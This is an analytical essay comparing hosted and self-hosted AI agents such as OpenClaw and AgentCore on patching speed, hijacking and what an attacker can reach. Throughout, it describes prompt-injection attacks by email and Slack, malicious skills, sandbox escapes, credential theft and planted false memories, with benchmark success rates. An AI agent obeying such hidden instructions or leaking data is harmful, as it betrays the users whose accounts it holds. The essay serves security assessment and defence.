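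A harness should run a tool only when the model calls it. In the affected products, an attacker could trigger a tool without a call from the model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests did not prevent this, because the attack bypassed the model.

AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that in AgentCore, a service for running agents, anyone logged in to a customer's managed harness could run the tools configured there. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source toolkit, an attacker who could tamper with a session's record could forge a human's approval. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity of this flaw at 9.3 out of 10 (*CVE-2026-18236*, 2026). In two of Vercel's packages, malicious code already inside the sandbox could use tools outside it.

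The repairs were consistent with the case for hosting. AWS added a check on its own servers and told customers in its bulletin that they did not need to do anything. Google and Vercel released new versions, which each developer had to install. trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, a technical analysis, found no public record of attacks using any of these flaws.

AWS was the last to finish its fix. According to trackr.live, Vercel published its fixes on 10 July and Google on 16 July, whereas AWS's bulletin lists the harness as affected until 31 July. A developer who installed Google's update within two weeks therefore had a repaired product before AWS's customers did, though one who waited until September had it well after them. A diligent self-hoster can be ahead of a provider's customers, who have to wait for the provider to finish the fix. These dates don't show which company worked fastest, since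 Ingber and Ivgi may have reported the flaws at different times.

In the example with 40,000 copies, the provider's customers would be exposed for as long as the average self-hoster if the provider took about six weeks longer than the open-source project to produce a fix.

### Did AWS fix Strands?

AWS correctly announced that it had fully addressed CoreBreak, but its bulletin covers only the managed harness in AgentCore. Some coverage also correctly described Strands, AWS's open-source library for building agents, as unpatched. According to trackr.live, the Strands code still behaved in the old way in early August, and the problem had no catalogue number and no fixed version to install.

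AWS does not treat this behaviour as a flaw in Strands. *Trusted Message History*, in the Strands Agents documentation, states that an agent trusts its message history and that developers must not add material from people they don't trust. It says developers who have to accept such material should filter it first. trackr.live considers the behaviour a legitimate way to resume an interrupted task and says the danger lies in applications that let outsiders write to the history.

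The confusion is understandable, because AWS patched other flaws in Strands's companion package of ready-made tools that same month. AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) dealt with weak separation between different tenants' memories, and users had to upgrade to version 0.8.3. Less than three weeks later, AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) described a way to bypass the approval step in a tool that runs Python code, and users had to upgrade again, to 0.8.5. That summer, AWS fixed its hosted product for everyone, but users of its open-source package had to install two updates themselves.

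Some customers who run their agents on AWS's servers did not get the CoreBreak repair. These customers run their own agent code on AgentCore without the managed harness. AWS's *Security and access controls* states that they have "no server-side protection" against this kind of input, so they have to write the check themselves. AWS still maintains the machines and keeps sessions apart.

Google's cloud customers had a similar experience with an earlier ADK flaw that let a stranger run code on the server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-344* lists copies on Cloud Run and GKE, two Google services for running customers' programs, among those affected. Google had released a fix, but the customers had to deploy it. Who maintains the affected copy matters more for patching than who owns the servers it runs on.

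### Evidence from older software

Companies were choosing between running software themselves and renting it long before AI agents existed. In July 2025, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint Server, Microsoft's document-sharing software, which those organisations ran on their own machines. SharePoint Online, the version that Microsoft hosts, was unaffected, so supporters of hosting can fairly cite this case.

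The SharePoint attacks are weaker evidence about patching speed, because the flaws did not affect SharePoint Online and Microsoft did not have to rush a patch to it. The earliest victims could not have protected themselves by updating promptly, because Microsoft's 8 July updates fixed only part of the problem and Microsoft did not start releasing complete fixes until 20 July. Customers also had to replace cryptographic keys, because an attacker who had stolen them could get back into a patched server.

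Insurers have data on many more companies. At-Bay, an American cyber insurer, reported in 2024 that customers who managed their own VPN (the system that lets staff connect to the office network from outside) were several times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as those with a cloud-managed VPN or none. At-Bay has reason to get the numbers right because it loses money if it misjudges such risks, but it also sells security services and gains when customers worry about the systems they run themselves. The comparison group includes companies with no VPN, which give attackers one less way in, and companies that manage their own VPN may have older equipment in general. The figures are consistent with self-managed systems going unpatched for longer, but they don't isolate the effect of patching.

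### Where central patching falls short

A provider can only patch quickly what it accepts as a flaw. Before the CoreBreak repair, AWS regarded the same behaviour in its managed harness as the customer's problem. A June 2026 copy of its documentation describes all input to the harness as trusted and says the harness did not filter it, which left filtering to customers. In August, AWS gave the behaviour a catalogue number and announced the repair. For Strands and for customers' own code on AgentCore, it has kept to the documentation. Publishing a warning takes the provider much less work than changing the product, but it protects only the customers who read it and act on it. OpenClaw's maintainers also treat some problems as the user's responsibility, but their users can change the code if they disagree.

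Customers also have trouble checking a repair they can't see. OpenClaw's fixes come with a version number and public code, so users can check whether they have them. trackr.live points out that AWS's repair came with neither, and suggests that customers who need proof for an auditor send the harness a harmless test request every few months and keep the reply. Few small customers will do this, so most have to trust the provider's word that the hole is closed.

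Finally, a faulty update that reaches every machine at once can break them all. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers that run its software. It withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Those machines belonged to CrowdStrike's customers, so the risk applies to any automatic update, not only to hosted software. Software makers can reduce the risk by updating a few machines before the rest. The twelve-hour spread in OpenClaw's sample settings does this to some extent, since it gives the maintainers a chance to withdraw a bad release before every copy has installed it. However, it also means that the last copies wait up to 18 hours for a good release.

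## Is a hosted agent harder to hijack?

An attacker can hijack an agent even when patches have removed every flaw in its software. The attacker can put instructions in text the agent will read, which is called prompt injection, or get a user to install a malicious skill. An email reaches the model the same way whether the harness runs on a laptop or in a provider's cloud, so hosting alone doesn't stop either attack. A provider can make a hijack less likely by choosing a more resistant model, screening text and restricting which skills users can install. Tests from 2026 show that such choices can have a large effect, though self-hosters can make most of them too.

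### What the agent reads

An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need to contact the agent, and the user may not notice anything wrong. In an example from *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), hidden instructions in a Slack message make the agent send a summary of the user's conversations to a channel the attacker chose. The user still gets the to-do list she asked for, and it looks normal.

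A sandbox doesn't prevent hijacking, because the agent has to read messages and send replies from inside it. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) recommends sandboxing but warns that outside content can still manipulate a sandboxed agent into misusing whatever it is allowed to use.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, runs on Microsoft's servers and has had this problem more than once. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three ways to make it leak a company's data. The attacker only had to send an email, which the victim didn't need to open. If Copilot retrieved the email while handling a later request from the victim, it followed the instructions inside. Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak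 zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), and the researchers knew of no real attacks.

Central patching worked well here. The public learned of the flaws 18 days after the last repair, when no customer was still running the old version. Copilot's resistance to hijacking is less encouraging, because researchers had already found a similar flaw, EchoLeak, in 2025. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers' verdict that "too little progress has been made" since. Simonovich's employer, Cato Networks, sells AI security products and so benefits from a gloomy verdict, but other researchers had also compromised Copilot in the meantime. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes an August case in which malicious links and false entries in Copilot's memory made it leak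 sensitive data. Microsoft fixed that on its servers too and can keep closing the routes by which data leaves, but the model still can't reliably distinguish the text of an email from a user's request.

Other providers have had similar flaws. In August, Atlassian, which makes workplace software, fixed one that let a single crafted link make its Rovo assistant leak company data (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*). According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), a researcher's attack could still extract personal data from users of Elon Musk's Grok in August, although the company behind Grok had known about it since June. Those users couldn't fix the assistant themselves and could only stop using it.

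None of these cases shows how often attackers hijack hosted agents compared with self-hosted ones. Researchers tend to test well-known products, and a flaw they report privately may never have harmed anyone.

### What the agent installs

OpenClaw users can get skills from ClawHub, a public registry. In early 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that the security company Koi Security checked 2,857 skills and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. By 5 February, researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts. Their skills installed programs that stole API keys, cryptocurrency wallets and passwords saved in browsers from Mac and Windows computers.

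Bitdefender, another security company, found at least 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, which is under 8%, while *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites over 800 and puts them at roughly 20% of the registry. The registry was probably growing quickly between counts. The problem also outlasted the first clean-up. *SKILLLITE* mentions a June report by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, about a fake "DeepSeek-Claw" skill that tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps.

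According to MITRE's (2026) investigation of OpenClaw, a malicious skill doesn't have to break into a system, because it can instruct the system to compromise itself. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) connected an OpenClaw agent on a Mac mini to real accounts on Gmail and the payment service Stripe, then tried to make it do twelve harmful things, such as issuing refunds or leaking private data. Across four models, the attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time against an untouched agent, 68.3% after the researchers installed a malicious skill, and 74.4% after they planted false memories.

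The model has little chance to block a malicious skill, because installing the skill puts the attacker's material in place, and any program bundled with it can run without the model examining what it does. The best defence in that study was a checklist that the agent went through before acting. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the checklist cut the success rate of false-memory attacks from 89.2% to 17.5%, but that of malicious skills only from 88.5% to 63.8%.

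A hosted copy of OpenClaw may install the same skills if its provider allows them. Hosting would have blocked part of the ClawHub campaign, because a provider's machine usually runs Linux and holds none of the user's saved browser passwords. But a skill can also consist of plain-language instructions, such as to forward certain emails, and these work equally well on any machine. *ASTELD* points out that scanners that look for malicious code can miss such skills, which may contain none.

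Reviewers would still catch many malicious skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 from ClawHub and found that most were familiar kinds of software theft adapted to a new format. Some were worse, such as project-init. After one use, it made the agent fetch and run the attacker's code in every later session, even if the user never invoked it again. A provider that deletes the sandbox after each task but carries the agent's skills and settings over to the next might not end the attack.

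A provider could refuse to install anything it hasn't reviewed. This would have protected its customers from most of the ClawHub campaign, but it would also give them fewer skills to choose from. Self-hosters can be just as strict, but they have to judge each skill themselves, and the attackers had falsified the names and download counts that self-hosters might have relied on.

### Six versions of OpenClaw

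*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) compared local and cloud versions of OpenClaw. The team gave six products the same 205 harmful requests and counted how many each agent carried out. The requests fall into 13 categories that follow the course of a break-in: scouting a target, preparing tools, getting in, running malicious commands, surviving a restart, gaining higher privileges, avoiding detection, stealing credentials, exploring the system, moving to other machines, collecting files, sending data out and causing damage.

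| Product | Company | Where it runs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Open-source project | User's machine | 19.4% |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | User's machine | 49.5% |
| QClaw | Tencent | User's machine | 54.9% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | Cloud | 40.8% |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | Cloud | 29.6% |
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | Cloud | 16.0% |

The local products average 41% and the cloud products 29%, but this difference is poor evidence that hosting makes an agent harder to hijack, because the products used different models. OpenClaw ran on GPT-5.4 mini, AutoClaw on GLM-4.6V, QClaw on Claude Sonnet 4 and KimiClaw on Kimi K2.5. A model that refuses more requests makes its product look safer wherever the product runs. Each company had also changed OpenClaw, with different tools and filters. The local products differ from one another by up to 35 percentage points, almost three times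 the gap between the two averages.

The researchers also ran OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5, the model KimiClaw uses, which allows a fairer comparison. Adding up their results by category gives 50 successful attacks out of 205 (24.4%) for OpenClaw, while 84 succeeded against KimiClaw.

| Category | Tests | OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | KimiClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to other machines | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Running malicious commands | 12 | 0 | 6 |
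| Preparing tools | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| Exploring the system | 29 | 14 | 20 |
| Stealing credentials | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Sending data out | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| All 13 categories | 205 | 50 | 84 |

The widest gap is in lateral movement, where an attack spreads to other machines on the network. These attacks succeeded in 8.3% of tests on OpenClaw and 66.7% on KimiClaw. Twelve tests is a small sample, but the overall difference of 34 attacks is hard to attribute to chance. KimiClaw did better at protecting credentials and not sending data out, which may matter most to a user with a private mailbox.

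KimiClaw did worse overall despite having a filter that OpenClaw lacks. Its web page blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms, such as the locations of password files. A filter like this stops only the wordings on its list. It also checks only what the user types, so it wouldn't catch instructions in an email that the agent fetches later.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the software around the model, which in KimiClaw gave the agent more freedom to chain tools and continue through many steps. This is plausible, though they didn't test the differences one at a time. If they are right, the cloud itself may have had little to do with the result. KimiClaw can connect to an OpenClaw gateway either in the cloud or on the user's own machine, and the researchers describe its design as identical in both cases. The comparison shows that a provider can take an open-source agent,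 keep the model, add a filter and still produce one that carries out more harmful requests, but it doesn't show that hosting makes agents easier to hijack.

Some of these requests are not very harmful. An agent that lists its machine's network settings counts as failing a scouting test, although an owner might ask for the same thing while fixing the Wi-Fi. Scouting and exploring account for 26 of the 40 successful attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini. Without those two categories, the success rates in the Kimi K2.5 comparison fall to 15% for OpenClaw and 31% for KimiClaw, but KimiClaw's is still about twice as high.

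The study also measures only whether the agent carried out a request, not how far the damage would spread. An agent that obeys an order to delete every file gets the same score on a disposable cloud machine as on a laptop full of family photographs. So a hosted agent could fail more of these tests and still harm its owner less.

### How much can better software do?

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) varies the software and the model separately. Its benchmark, SafeClawArena, has 406 tasks. In 100 of them the attacker supplies a malicious skill, in 60 the attacker tampers with the agent's memory or settings, and in another 100 a document contains hidden instructions. In the other 146, credentials may leak while the agent works. Each task ran in a fresh container, a kind of sandbox, that held fake credentials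 with unique markers. A program then looked for the markers in nine places, including the agent's replies, outgoing messages and logs. For the hidden-instruction tasks, it checked whether the agent had followed the document's instructions instead of the user's.

In tests of three platforms with five models each, attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time on OpenClaw, 51.7% on Nvidia's NemoClaw and 34.9% on SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with extra defences. NemoClaw's main addition in this test was to separate the gateway from the part that runs tools, yet its attack success rate was less than two percentage points below OpenClaw's. Providers advertise isolation more than almost anything else. It can limit the damage when an agent follows a malicious instruction, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to follow one.

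SeClaw's defences helped some models far more than others. With GPT-5.4, the attack success rate fell from 69.7% on OpenClaw to 21.9% on SeClaw. With Claude Opus 4.6, it was 21.9% on OpenClaw and only one percentage point lower on SeClaw. Someone running GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw could therefore have reached the same rate by switching either to SeClaw or to Claude Opus 4.6. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, instructions hidden in documents succeeded more often on SeClaw (71%) than on OpenClaw (58%). A provider has to retest its defences whenever it changes the model, because results for one model are a poor guide to results for another.

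The study also gives rough figures for what a provider might add. Screening incoming text with a second model lowered the success rate of the attacks it was meant to stop by only 6 points. Checking what a skill was allowed to do lowered it by 28. The most effective change was not loading the plugins that come with some skills. These plugins run inside the gateway without going through the model, and malicious ones succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw. SeClaw doesn't load them, so the malicious ones never succeeded there, but its users lose the harmless ones too.

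*AutoRedClaw* (2026), a benchmark from October, found a similar trade-off. In one of its two sets of tests, attacks succeeded 56.2% of the time on NemoClaw and 13.0% on SeClaw, but SeClaw scored 52.8% for ordinary usefulness, compared with NemoClaw's 74.0%. A provider that sells convenience has a reason to choose weaker security than SeClaw's, because customers notice a missing feature every day but don't notice when an attack fails.

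Neither benchmark compared hosted agents with self-hosted ones, and SeClaw doesn't require a provider. A self-hoster can install it and can switch to a more resistant model by changing a setting. A provider has the advantage of being able to do both for people who would never do so themselves, but customers can't easily find out whether it has. Even a good test score may not help them. *AutoRedClaw* reports that at most 1% of the attacks in two widely used older benchmarks succeed against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet GPT-5.4 followed 61% of the hidden instructions when Niu and colleagues ran it on OpenClaw.

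## What can an attacker reach after taking over an agent?

How much damage a provider's infrastructure can contain depends on which of the agent's powers the attacker uses. When promoting Perplexity Computer, Aravind Srinivas argued that anything malicious an agent runs stays inside a cloud sandbox. That may be true of a malicious program, but an attacker could still use the agent's access to the user's mailbox, which is outside the sandbox.

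An attacker who takes over an agent can reach the files and programs on its machine, and any other devices that machine can connect to. They can also reach the credentials the agent uses to access accounts, and the connected accounts themselves, such as mail or a calendar. The agent's stored memory is also within reach, and it holds details of past tasks and shapes future ones. On shared infrastructure, the attacker might reach other tenants too.

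Theft of an agent's credentials is worse than misuse of its connected accounts through the agent. An attacker who copies the token for a mailbox can read the mail from another computer until someone cancels the token. Without the token, an attacker who controls the agent can use the mailbox only through the agent's tools, and only while the agent is running.

### An agent with its user's powers

OpenClaw's gateway holds the settings and the user's credentials, and sandboxing is off by default, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. If the gateway runs on the user's everyday laptop, an attacker who controls the agent can do most of what the user could do at the keyboard, including opening documents, starting programs and connecting to other devices on the home network.

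The laptop also holds transcripts of everything she has discussed with the agent. OpenClaw saves them as files and warns that any program able to read her files can read them. It keeps its WhatsApp login and its keys for model companies on the same disk. A hijacked agent that can open files can therefore collect several credentials and a long history of conversations without using the mail tool.

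The gateway can also run commands on other devices that users pair with it, such as a Mac. By default, the Mac doesn't require approval for these commands either. Someone who rents a server to keep the agent away from her laptop loses much of that separation if she then pairs the laptop with the gateway.

An attacker who can change the gateway's settings can decide what the agent may do later. OpenClaw gives its owner's agent a tool for changing some settings, and the program kept a list of settings the model must not change. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* explains that the list was missing some newer settings. A hijacked model with access to the tool could therefore make lasting changes to how the agent ran commands and where it forwarded credentials.

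### Claw Chain

A sandbox is meant to keep an attacker from reaching the user's machine. In April 2026 the data-security company Cyera reported four flaws to OpenClaw's maintainers, two of which completely defeated a sandbox. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026), published on 15 May, starts with the attacker's code already running inside OpenShell, one of the sandboxes OpenClaw supports. A malicious plugin or a prompt injection could put the code there.

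The most severe flaw, rated 9.6 out of 10, let code running in the sandbox write files outside it. An attacker could use this to change the agent's settings or leave a backdoor on the host machine. A similar flaw let the code read files outside the sandbox, including stored credentials. Another exposed API keys and tokens through commands that had passed OpenClaw's safety checks. The last let a program on the machine impersonate the owner and take control of the gateway and its scheduled tasks.

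An attacker who combined them could start in the sandbox, take over the host, and then reach the business systems that the agent had permission to use. Cyera, which sells products that watch for such behaviour, adds that each step looks like an agent's normal work to conventional security tools. The point is still reasonable, because agents routinely read files and run commands.

The maintainers fixed all four flaws in version 2026.4.22, according to The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors*. Cyera also cites two search engines for internet-connected devices, one of which found about 65,000 publicly accessible OpenClaw servers and the other 180,000. Like the scans earlier in the year, these counts leave out agents on private laptops, which were just as vulnerable to attacks through something the agent reads or installs.

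The two file flaws mattered only to users who had turned sandboxing on. With it off, a hijacked agent could read and write the user's files even after the flaws were fixed. Sandboxing still made an attack harder, because the attacker needed an unpatched flaw as well as a hijacked agent.

### A separate machine with its own accounts

Self-hosters can also limit what an agent can reach from the start. OpenClaw recommends running an agent shared by a company team on a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with its own system user, browser profile and accounts. It also advises against signing that machine in to a personal Apple or Google account or a personal password manager.

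A private user could do the same with a spare Mac mini by giving the agent its own email address and forwarding only the messages she wants it to handle. An attacker who took over this agent would find an almost empty computer and those few messages. A hosted agent with access to her main mailbox would expose much more, so a careful self-hoster can be better protected than a provider's customer.

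This arrangement makes the agent less useful because it can't search ten years of her correspondence or answer people from her usual address. The Mac mini may also be able to connect to other devices in her home unless she puts it on a separate network. A hosted customer can connect a dedicated mailbox too, which removes most of the self-hoster's advantage, because what an attacker can reach here depends more on the connected accounts than on the machine running the agent.

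### How Anthropic moved credentials out of the sandbox

Anthropic's first design for Claude Managed Agents ran in the company's cloud but had much the same weakness as an agent on a laptop. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the harness, the session record, the code Claude wrote and the credentials all shared one container. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment, and an attacker who obtained the credentials could use them to start new, unrestricted sessions.

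Anthropic then separated the harness, the sandbox and the session. The session is a log of everything that has happened, and the service can only add entries to it. If a sandbox fails, the harness can start another, and if the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and carries on from the last entry.

Security was only one reason for the change. In the old design, a container failure ended the whole session, and engineers could hardly investigate faults because the container often held customers' data. The split also cut the typical wait for an agent's first response by roughly 60%, since a session no longer had to wait for a container it might not need.

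Suppose a customer has connected a mailbox through an MCP server. The model's call to fetch unread messages goes to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy looks up the mailbox credential in the customer's vault, contacts the mail service and returns the messages, so neither the sandbox nor the harness holds the credential. For code, the agent service uses a repository's access token when it sets up the sandbox, and the agent can then send changes back to the repository without handling the token.

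Anthropic could instead have left tokens in the sandbox and restricted what each one allowed. It considered this an obvious precaution but too weak to rely on, since later models may be able to do more with a limited token.

Pluto Security called the vault the service's strongest security feature. But it found that the agent can see anything a customer puts in a system prompt, an uploaded file or an ordinary environment variable, so the vault does not protect keys pasted there.

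This can also be done when the sandbox runs outside Anthropic's cloud. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a version on Vercel's servers in which a firewall adds credentials to requests as they leave the sandbox. According to Anthropic, customers who run their own sandbox can build a proxy that does the same.

OpenClaw has a comparable option for coding work, called cloud workers. The user keeps the gateway, and the work runs on a throwaway cloud machine. That machine gets credentials that expire after ten minutes and no lasting keys to a model, GitHub or a cloud account. The gateway still holds those keys, so it needs protecting wherever it runs. In all of these designs, the credentials are safer because the agent's code can't reach them, and who owns the machine running that code makes little difference.

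### What researchers reached on Google's platform

Other hosted platforms have kept credentials within the agent's reach. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a test of Agent Engine, the part of Google's Vertex AI platform that runs customers' agents. The researchers deployed an agent with a deliberately malicious tool and obtained the credentials of the account Google used to run the agent.

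By default, that account could read everything in the storage of the customer's cloud project, whatever the agent's job was. An agent built to answer questions about opening hours could have read the payroll files if the company kept them in the same project. The researchers also used the credentials to download software at the core of the service from some of Google's restricted repositories. An attacker could study that software for further flaws.

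The stolen token also nominally covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive. But using these services requires a separate permission that Google doesn't grant by default, and Unit 42 accepts that this requirement was an effective barrier.

Google responded by rewriting its documentation to explain which accounts its agents use. It advised customers to replace the default account with their own, giving it only the permissions the agent needs. It has also changed the deployment process that the researchers used. Google confirmed that separate controls prevent the default account from altering production images, the master copies from which the service starts its agents. Reading those images exposes Google's trade secrets, but an attacker who altered them could have put code into other companies' agents.

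Unit 42 wrote the malicious agent itself, so the experiment shows what a hijacked agent could reach but doesn't test how easy hijacking one would be. An attacker would also need to make a legitimate agent fetch the credentials, which is plausible if the agent can run code but less so if it has only a few narrow tools.

### What researchers reached on Amazon's platform

AWS's AgentCore includes a Code Interpreter that runs each session's code in its own small virtual machine. BeyondTrust (2026), which sells access-management software, showed that code in the interpreter's sandbox mode could exchange data with an outside server, although AWS described the mode as offering "complete isolation with no external access". It also showed that an attacker could use this to control the session remotely and steal any data the interpreter had permission to read. Unit 42 reported the same weakness two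 and a half months later.

BeyondTrust reported the leak to AWS on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it within three days. AWS released a fix on 1 November, withdrew it within weeks, and announced on 23 December that it would change the description of sandbox mode instead. It rated the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and sent the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop. BeyondTrust disclosed the leak publicly on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed it on 15 April, 226 days after the first report.

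OpenClaw's maintainers, by comparison, fixed Claw Chain the same month they heard about it. Two cases are too few to show which side is generally faster, and AWS had to avoid breaking a feature that customers relied on. But AWS customers who had believed the original description could not have repaired the sandbox themselves, though they could switch to a private-network mode, which AWS recommended for complete isolation. haitmg.pl's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* reports that in a retest on 26 April, sandbox mode had improved, but private-network mode still leaked in the same way unless the customer added a DNS firewall, which filters lookups of internet addresses.

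Unit 42 also found that a service inside AgentCore's virtual machines released an agent's credentials without a safeguard that AWS has long offered on its ordinary servers. A common kind of web flaw in a customer's agent could have exposed those credentials. Since 14 February 2026, AWS has required the safeguard for newly deployed agents, and customers can now require it for older ones. The Code Interpreter still accepts requests with or without the safeguard. Pluto Security tried to reach the equivalent service from Anthropic's sandbox and could not.

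How much an attacker gains by taking over an agent depends on what the agent has permission to access. AWS's starter toolkit, which sets up an agent with a few commands, created a role (a set of permissions) that was far too broad. According to BeyondTrust, the role gave the agent read access to all the storage in the customer's AWS account, full access to one AWS database service and access to every secret in the account's password store.

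In a second report, which SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* dates to 8 April 2026, Unit 42 found that the toolkit's role also gave each agent power over the customer's other agents. A hijacked agent could read and alter their memories, download their software, start them, and run code with the permissions of any interpreter in the account. An attacker who took over even a company's least important agent could therefore reach the one that handles its finances.

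AWS responded by adding a warning to its documentation, and told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system". The advice is correct, but people who use a starter toolkit are the least likely to write their own permissions. In late June, *AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026) still described the toolkit as shipping with the broad role.

None of these teams reported reaching another customer's data. The agents that Unit 42 could read and alter on AgentCore all belonged to one account. Unit 42 also found a link for uploading files to AWS's internal storage, but AWS confirmed that it worked only for one narrow logging purpose. BeyondTrust defeated the network isolation but still praised AWS for giving each session a full virtual machine, and wrote that some competitors offer less. The isolation between customers therefore held, even though the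 protections around each customer's own data were often weak.

### False memories

An attacker may prefer to leave something behind in the agent's memory. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single email could plant a lasting false memory. They put one malicious email among ordinary ones on a real mail server and had the agent process the inbox. The attacker could not see the agent's reaction or try again.

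An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored a false memory, its reply to the user gave no sign of this, and the memory changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit and Sonnet 4.6. It also worked on two other agents and against several defences.

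Agents are especially vulnerable to this when they check the inbox on a schedule, because the user isn't watching and the agent messages her only if something seems to need her attention. She could read the memory files, but few people do, and the files grow every week.

Zhang and colleagues did not test hosted services, but one hosted assistant had a similar weakness. Radware (2026) announced ZombieAgent, a flaw in ChatGPT that could let an attacker gain lasting control over the assistant and take data out from OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI had patched it on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

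In Claude Managed Agents, each session starts with no memory unless the customer attaches a memory store. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that the agent can write to an attached store by default and several sessions can share one. A false memory saved in one session can then mislead every other session that shares the store. Customers can prevent this by making the store read-only, but then the agent can't save anything new to it.

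The hosted store makes repairs easier. Anthropic keeps every version of a memory for at least 30 days, so a customer can find out which session wrote a false entry and restore the old text. A self-hoster who keeps OpenClaw's memory files under version control can do the same, but in both cases someone has to notice the false entry first.

### One email, two agents

Suppose a user works for a small software company and lets her agent use her mail, her calendar and the company's code repository. She receives an email that looks like a delivery notice but contains hidden instructions for the agent to find messages about contracts, send copies to a stranger and remember to do the same with new ones. Suppose too that the model follows these instructions. Whether it does depends much more on the model and its software than on where the agent runs.

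In one version, the agent is OpenClaw, running on her laptop with the default settings. In the other, it runs in Claude Managed Agents with its credentials in a vault and a memory store attached. The agent normally needs approval there to use mail and calendar tools connected through MCP servers, but she has turned this requirement off so that it can work while she is out.

| What the attacker may reach | Agent on her laptop | Agent in a hosted sandbox |
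|---|---|---|
| Machine and network | Her documents, saved browser data, devices on her home network and any paired computers | The sandbox, including its copy of the code and any files she uploaded |
| Credentials | Tokens for mail, calendar and code, plus her key for the model | None from the vault; any key she left in a file or prompt |
| Connected accounts | Reads her mail and sends messages as her; changes her calendar; alters the company's code | Reads her mail and sends messages as her; changes her calendar; alters the company's code |
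| Stored memory | Reads past conversations and plants false memories | Reads the attached store and plants false memories, which she can roll back |
| Other tenants | None, though anyone sharing her gateway is affected | None, unless the isolation between customers also fails |

In the first two rows, an attacker who takes over the hosted agent can reach much less. The user's personal files are safe, and the attacker can't copy the mail token to keep reading her messages after the agent stops. These benefits are large, especially for someone who would otherwise run OpenClaw on the laptop that holds her tax returns and family photographs.

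The attacker gets into the connected accounts in both versions, and most of the harm in this example comes from that access. Her mailbox also receives password-reset links for other services, so an attacker who can read it may get into accounts she never connected to the agent. The attacker's changes to the company's code may end up on her colleagues' and customers' computers. Restricting the sandbox's network access doesn't stop the attacker from stealing the contracts, because the agent can email them using the mail tool, which runs outside the sandbox.

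Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a successful test of an attack similar to the hosted version of this example. The target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that can search a user's mailbox and the web to write a report. The researchers sent one email with hidden instructions to a test mailbox. When the user asked for a report on the day's messages, the agent found an employee's name and address in another email and sent them to the researchers' server. The final version of the attack worked every time they repeated it.

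The data left from OpenAI's cloud, so a company's own security tools, which monitor its computers and network, could not detect the theft. This made it harder to detect than a theft through an agent on an office laptop. Radware, which sells protection for agents, demonstrated the attack only with Gmail but expected it to work with other connections, including calendars and GitHub. It reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Radware had no evidence that criminals had used the flaw.

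In either version of the example, the user could have protected her accounts better by limiting what the agent may do in them. If she had left approval on for the hosted mail tool, the agent would have had to ask before sending the contracts, though this helps only if she reads the request. She could also have let it draft messages without sending them and read the calendar without changing it. With those limits and no web access, the attacker would still control the hosted agent, but the code repository would be the only connected account the agent could use to pass the contents of her email to anyone else.

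## How is an incident detected, stopped and cleaned up?

Suppose the user in the last example learns that her agent has emailed contracts to a stranger. Someone has to confirm the problem, stop the agent, revoke its credentials, find out what it did, restore a clean state and tell the people affected. Microsoft advises companies dealing with an AI incident to start containing it first, investigate while containment continues, and put one person in command. A single commander is easy to arrange when the agent runs on the user's own laptop, but harder when a customer, a provider and a mail company each control part of the response.

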